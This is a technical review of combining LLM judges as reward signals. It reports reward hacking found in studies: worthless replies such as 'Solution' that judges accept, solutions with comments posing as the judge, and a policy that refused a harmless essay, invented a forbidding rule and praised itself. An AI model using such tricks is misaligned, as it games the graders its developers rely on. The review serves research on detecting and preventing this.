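Liu and colleagues used language model judges to reward the policy directly. Besides the single-judge runs from the first section, they trained the same small model with two judges. Their method, RaRE, changes the plain mean of the two grades in two ways.

The first change gives confident judges more weight. Each judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is calculated from the probabilities the judge assigns to each grade. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a weight of 1, while a judge split evenly between 2 and 5 has a variance of 2.25 and a weight of about 0.31. Together they give a reward of 3.88, which is closer to 4 than the plain mean of 3.75.

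The second change drops disputed outputs by replacing each one's reward with the average reward of the remaining outputs in its group, so the disputed output's advantage is zero.

GPT-4o-mini graded the trained policies on the English part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the training judges, so Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade some of the answers.

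| Source of the training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | not given |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, mean with dropping | 0.295 | not given |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 | not given |
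| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

As in EvoLM, the policy trained on the plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades scored between the policies trained with each judge alone. Dropping disputed outputs raised its score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the policy trained with DeepSeek alone. But GLM-5.3-Flash scored it below the DeepSeek policy, so the advantage over DeepSeek alone depends on the grader.

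The evidence is stronger for combining dropping with confidence weights, which ranked first with both graders and beat DeepSeek alone by 2.3 points with the outside grader. Used separately, neither change helped this pair of judges much. Confidence weights without dropping scored 0.330, and dropping with a plain mean scored 0.295, which was lower than either judge alone. When Liu and colleagues took the reward from GPT-4o-mini alone and used DeepSeek only to decide which outputs to drop, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without dropping.

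### The uneven effect of the threshold

The results also depend heavily on how much disagreement the filter allows. With a threshold of 0.30, the filter drops an output if the two grades differ by more than 30% of the scale. The table shows scores for policies trained with different thresholds. Liu and colleagues scored each pair on a different part of HealthBench, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

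| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | Outputs dropped | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.314 | 0% | 0.331 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | 14% | not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.301 | 9% | 0.235 |
| 0.30 | 0.330 | 5% | 0.365 |
| 0.35 | 0.273 | 2% | 0.337 |

For Gemini and DeepSeek, three of the four thresholds made the policy worse than dropping no outputs. Liu and colleagues explain that a strict threshold removes too much of the training signal and a loose one keeps too many bad grades. That could explain why a middle threshold worked best, but not why dropping only 2% of outputs gave 0.273, well below the 0.314 with no dropping and close to the untrained model's 0.266.

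Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Gemini and DeepSeek gave whole-number grades from 1 to 10, and the published formula divides the gap between them by 9. A gap of 2 points then counts as 0.22 and a gap of 3 as 0.33, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 drop exactly the same outputs. If the runs followed that formula, the difference between 0.301 and 0.330 comes entirely from chance. It is almost twice the gain of 0.016 that the best threshold achieved over no dropping. (This comparison of the thresholds is a calculation, not a point that Liu and colleagues make.)

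With confidence weights, the grades are averages that can take any value, so each threshold drops a different set of outputs. Even so, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.30 increased the score from 0.235 to 0.365, which is surprisingly large for a change of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The researchers chose 0.30 using one half of the test questions and confirmed a score of 0.362 on the other half. Both halves tested the same trained policy, so this check guards against a lucky choice of questions but not against a lucky training run. The published margins of error for HealthBench have the same limitation.

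The science experiments are more reliable in this respect because Liu and colleagues trained each policy five times with different random seeds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they again used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini with confidence weights. All four thresholds they tried beat no dropping by 0.7 to 3.1 points on the half used to choose the threshold. On the other half, the best threshold scored 0.412, compared with 0.372 without dropping and 0.406 for the best single judge. The lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

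The results give reasonable evidence that dropping disputed outputs improves a confidence-weighted pair of judges. The evidence that the full method beats a well-chosen single judge is weaker and comes mainly from one medical policy.

### Four responses to disagreement

A developer whose judges disagree can ignore the disagreement, penalize it, drop the output, or let the lowest grade decide, which gives each judge a veto. One disputed output from Liu and colleagues shows how these options differ. The question was whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to respect the refusal, but the policy's answer argued for overriding it. GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

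Suppose the group contains seven other answers, and both judges give a 4 to four of them and a 3 to the other three. The table shows what the disputed answer would earn. (The seven other answers are invented, and the results are direct calculations.)

| Response to disagreement | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it (mean) | 3.48 | −0.18 |
| Penalize it (mean minus half the variance) | 2.33 | −1.76 |
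| Drop the output | 3.57 | 0 |
| Allow a veto (minimum) | 1.96 | −2.00 |

DeepSeek's objection was correct in this case because the answer contradicted the rubric. Only the penalty and the veto train the policy to avoid such answers. Dropping the answer prevents GPT-4o-mini's mistake from being rewarded but also discards DeepSeek's objection. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter may exclude outputs on which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses.

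If DeepSeek had misread a good answer, the numbers would be the same but the ranking of the four responses would reverse. The veto would strongly discourage a good answer, while dropping it would lose only one training example. Dropping therefore suits panels whose low grades are often accidents, such as parsing failures, and a veto suits panels whose low grades usually reflect real faults. The experiments with reward models are consistent with this. The minimum did well when Coste and colleagues gave the panel many false labels that could lead to overrating, and it came last on assistant replies in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues.

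Dropping would also have neutralized all three exploits in the earlier table of five grades, because each has a gap of at least 4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But it would not have made them less likely, so a policy that already produces them would keep doing so. Liu and colleagues tried to make use of dropped outputs by regrading them later in training with the help of the updated policy. For Gemini and DeepSeek, this gave scores of 0.248 to 0.284, compared with 0.295 for the same kind of training without regrading.

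Much of the disagreement may reflect different levels of strictness. In four later training runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter dropped about a quarter of all outputs, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher grade to 99.6% of the dropped outputs. For those outputs, a veto that took the minimum grade would have been almost the same as using DeepSeek alone. A constant difference in strictness can also trigger the filter when the judges rank outputs identically. If one judge gives three outputs 5, 4 and 3 and the other gives them 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, a threshold of 0.30 drops all three.

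All four responses depend on the judges disagreeing. Liu and colleagues found two effects that these responses probably missed. For the four judges where they measured answer length, training raised the average from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700. On questions that described a clear medical emergency, all five policies trained with one judge and both policies trained with two judges and a filter scored lower than the untrained model.

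## Can any rule remove an error that most judges share?

No rule that works only from the grades can remove an error that every judge makes. The minimum can still catch an error that one judge avoids, as the earlier table of exploits showed, but the median cannot. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much harm shared errors do when a developer picks the best of many outputs. In training experiments, policies have found shared errors even when the judges came from different companies.

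### How many independent judges a panel is worth

As in the first section, let $s$ be the error that all the judges share on an output, and let $u$ be the rest of a judge's error. If $s$ and the judges' values of $u$ are all independent, the error in the mean of $J$ grades has variance $\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(u)/J$, so a larger panel shrinks only the second term.

Correlation gives another way to write this. Let each judge's total error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the sum of all $J$ errors is made up of $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean's error:

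$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\big(1 + (J-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/J$. The panel therefore does as well as

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Acharya and colleagues applied the same formula to their panels.

When the correlation between judges' errors is $\rho = 0.5$, five judges are worth 1.67 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.90. A panel of any size is worth less than $1/\rho$ independent judges, which is 2 in this case. At $\rho = 0.2$, five judges are worth 2.78 and the limit is 5.

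Afrin and Shihab tested reward models that graded the outputs of two small language models. They found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and two from the same family were equivalent to between 1.09 and 1.16.

These figures may be too low. True quality was unknown, so the researchers used another reward model's scores as a stand-in. Any noise in those scores adds equally to every judge's measured error, so it looks like error the judges share. If the stand-in is as noisy as the judges, four judges with independent errors appear to count as only 1.6 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that two stand-ins can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors.

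### How far selection overrates the winner

When best-of-n selection chooses among $K$ candidate outputs, Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's reward exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant by which the panel overrates all outputs to that prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the mean's error, and the proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the $K$ errors, and that largest error grows roughly with the square root of $\log K$. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best candidate, is at most twice the bound.

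The table applies the bound to 32 candidates when each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point.

| Judges | Independent errors | Average correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.86 |

With correlated errors, going from one judge to five lowers the bound by 0.59 points, and adding more judges can lower it by at most another 0.18. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 raises the bound by only 41%.

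The theorem extends to a search that reacts to earlier grades, but only if the errors on new outputs still average zero and are no more spread out than before. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards outputs that the judges overrate, which raises the average error. Afrin and Shihab say that their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

### Why the grades cannot reveal a shared error

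Suppose all five judges give output A an 8 and output B a 7. Those grades could be correct, or A could deserve a 4 and contain a trick that adds four points to every judge's grade. The grades are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the grades can distinguish them.

The general proof has the same form. Given any split of the grades into quality and error, we can add some amount $h$ to an output's quality and subtract $h$ from every judge's error on it. The amount can differ between outputs, as long as it averages zero across the outputs to a prompt. This changes the shared error but leaves every grade, and therefore every measure of disagreement, the same.

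Afrin and Shihab developed their bound on selection for the mean and other weighted averages, so it doesn't carry over directly to the median. The proof about shared error does carry over, because the grades are the same under both accounts, so any rule, including the median, gives the same result under both. Adding the same amount to every grade also moves the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation by that amount.

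With bell-shaped errors and an average correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.55 independent judges under the median, compared with 1.67 under the mean. (This is a calculation, not a result from the paper.)

A developer can remove more of the shared error by making assumptions about where it comes from. *From Many Voices to One* presents CARE, a method that treats grades as a mixture of true quality and hidden distractors, such as an output's length. CARE estimates both from the pattern of agreement among the judges. It reduced error by up to 25% on public benchmarks. The gain depends on the assumptions, and the method can't separate a trick from real quality if both raise the judges' grades in the same proportions.

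### An audit of six rules

Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules on real grades. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions with known answers. Five reward models scored the answers, and each rule chose one answer per problem. The covariance-weighted average in the table gives more weight to reward models whose errors overlap less with those of the other models.

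| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Covariance-weighted average | 13 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean | 12 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

No rule chose answers that were better or worse than the mean's by more than chance could explain. The rules differed more clearly in how much they overrated the answers they chose. With a correct answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0, the best single reward model overrated its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did. The minimum also overrated its choices more than the mean did, as did every other rule except the covariance-weighted average.

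Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model and lowered the overrating by 0.107.

The audit is too small to exclude useful differences between the rules. The small model got only 3% of its answers right, so most problems had no correct answer to choose. The results for the minimum and the mean differ by one problem. The audit also left out the median.

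### More calls to the same judge

Repeated grades from one judge also share that judge's lasting error, so they differ only in call noise. If the two have equal variance, $\rho$ is 0.5, so eight calls are worth 1.78 independent grades and no number of calls is worth more than two. Extra calls add even less when the judge is less noisy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from training. The policy, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour, which is the mean of eight repeated grades.

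The policy still learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Its solutions came to include comments that posed as remarks by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Taking the median of the eight votes would probably not have helped, because the median raises the reward for any trick that works on more than half of the calls.

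A test on fixed answers suggests the same about the median. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten worthless replies, such as a single colon or the word "Solution". One comparison was between a single verdict given without reasoning and the majority (the median) of five verdicts, each given after reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 87.6% of the worthless replies with the single verdict and 95.5% with the majority. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. On a set of general questions, though, the larger model's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. The comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of voting, but it does show that a majority of five verdicts can accept nearly every worthless reply.

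### Replies that many judges accept

Zhao and colleagues discovered these replies when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openers such as "Thought process:", which its judge accepted. They then tried the openers on other judges, all of which could see the correct answer. The table shows how often, in percent, five judges accepted four of the replies on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

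| Reply | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 70.0 | 92.4 | 29.0 | 8.5 | 57.7 |
| ":" | 86.6 | 91.7 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 53.6 |
| "Thought process:" | 87.8 | 88.7 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 23.8 |
| "Solution" | 88.6 | 88.5 | 35.9 | 9.9 | 32.2 |

These rates limit how often a panel's median could pass "Solution", however the judges' decisions are correlated. Qwen accepts it on 88.6% of problems and Llama on 88.5%, so both accept it on at least 77.1%. Any panel of three that includes them would give it a passing median on at least 77% of problems, whatever the third judge does. A panel of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude would do so on at most 39%.

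All five judges are now old models, and newer ones may reject these replies. Zhao and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The retrained judge accepted the ten test replies only 0.1% of the time. Retraining changes the judge's errors, which no aggregation rule can do, but developers must know what kind of trick to train against.

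### A panel whose reward rose while accuracy fell

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K by asking a judge "Is the answer correct?" and rewarding the probability of "Yes". When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers filled with empty assurances, such as a claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct.

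They then used four judges: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

The rule in this experiment averaged the logarithms of the four judges' probabilities, so one firm objection would have lowered the reward much more than under a plain mean. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain mean is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29%. The collapse suggests that objections were too weak or too rare to prevent it. Since most judges endorsed the bad solutions, the median would probably have rewarded them too.

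Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar pattern with reward models, which all rewarded replies written as lists. The four-judge experiment shows that using language models from different developers doesn't solve the problem.

### Tricks that carry over to judges outside training

A policy can learn to fool judges it never trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its grades, then trained policies against those judges.

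Policies trained with judges that graded without reasoning came close to the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it happened later with larger judges.

Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also got very high grades from gpt-oss-120b, but they did so by exploiting weaknesses in its grading. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one policy refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, added a marker for the end of its reply, and then praised the refusal in what looked like a separate assessment. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from this policy and found the same strategy throughout. gpt-oss-120b kept rewarding the strategy even after they rewrote its instructions to warn against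 it.

The same policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each output with one from a fixed model. Much stronger models scored lower, including Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. A panel of the Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would probably have rewarded the policy under any of the rules, including the minimum.

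The likely cause of the overlap with gpt-oss-120b is that the reasoning judges learned by copying its written reasoning, and may have copied its errors too. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges without that step, the policies trained on their grades fooled their own judge but not gpt-oss-120b. So judges may be more likely to share errors if one learned from another's outputs, even if they have different developers.

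### Detecting exploitation with a separate panel

A panel can also check for exploitation if the developer keeps the panel's grades out of the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions. One judge compared each answer with a list of criteria and supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria.

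The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so they did not count a trick that fooled even one member. The table shows the share of new marks that were wrong.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
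| gpt-oss-120b (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward therefore came increasingly from the judge's mistakes. HealthBench scores support this reading. The medical policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the policy trained with the stronger judge was still rising at the end.

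The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied a required claim, or addressed only a related topic. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these weaknesses come from the task of checking criteria rather than from one particular model. If so, the panel may share some of them, which the researchers say they can't rule out.

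One shared error came from the criteria. When the panel used them, it preferred the answer from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. Adding judges from other companies doesn't correct this error if they grade from the same criteria.

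### Information from outside the grades

Correct answers are the most reliable source of new information, and a policy may need only a few. In Rentschler and Roberts's mathematics experiment, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when the judge saw the correct answers to 10% of the training problems. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They tested this with the model judging itself, not with the panel of four.

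Measuring how much shared error remains takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab used exact answers to GSM8K problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on overrating. With 80 pairs of outputs, the limit was too loose to exclude anything, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

When a task has no exact answer, a developer can compare the reward with grades from a judge that is from another model family and not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 training steps, and treats the outside judge's score as the best available estimate of quality, not as the truth. That caution seems right, because outside judges can disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a developer's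 choice between the two could change whether training appeared to have gone wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. In successful training, this gap keeps closing. Under the weaker judge, it stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's grades peaked. The reward did not work as a warning sign because it kept rising almost to the end of training.

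Debate adds information by giving the judge an opponent's criticism to read. Kenton and colleagues used the same policy model as the solver, which wrote a solution, and as the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. The aggregation rule was still the mean of eight votes, as in the run without a critic.

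With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the policy trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without correct answers doesn't know when to stop training. Part of this stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver.

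The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.
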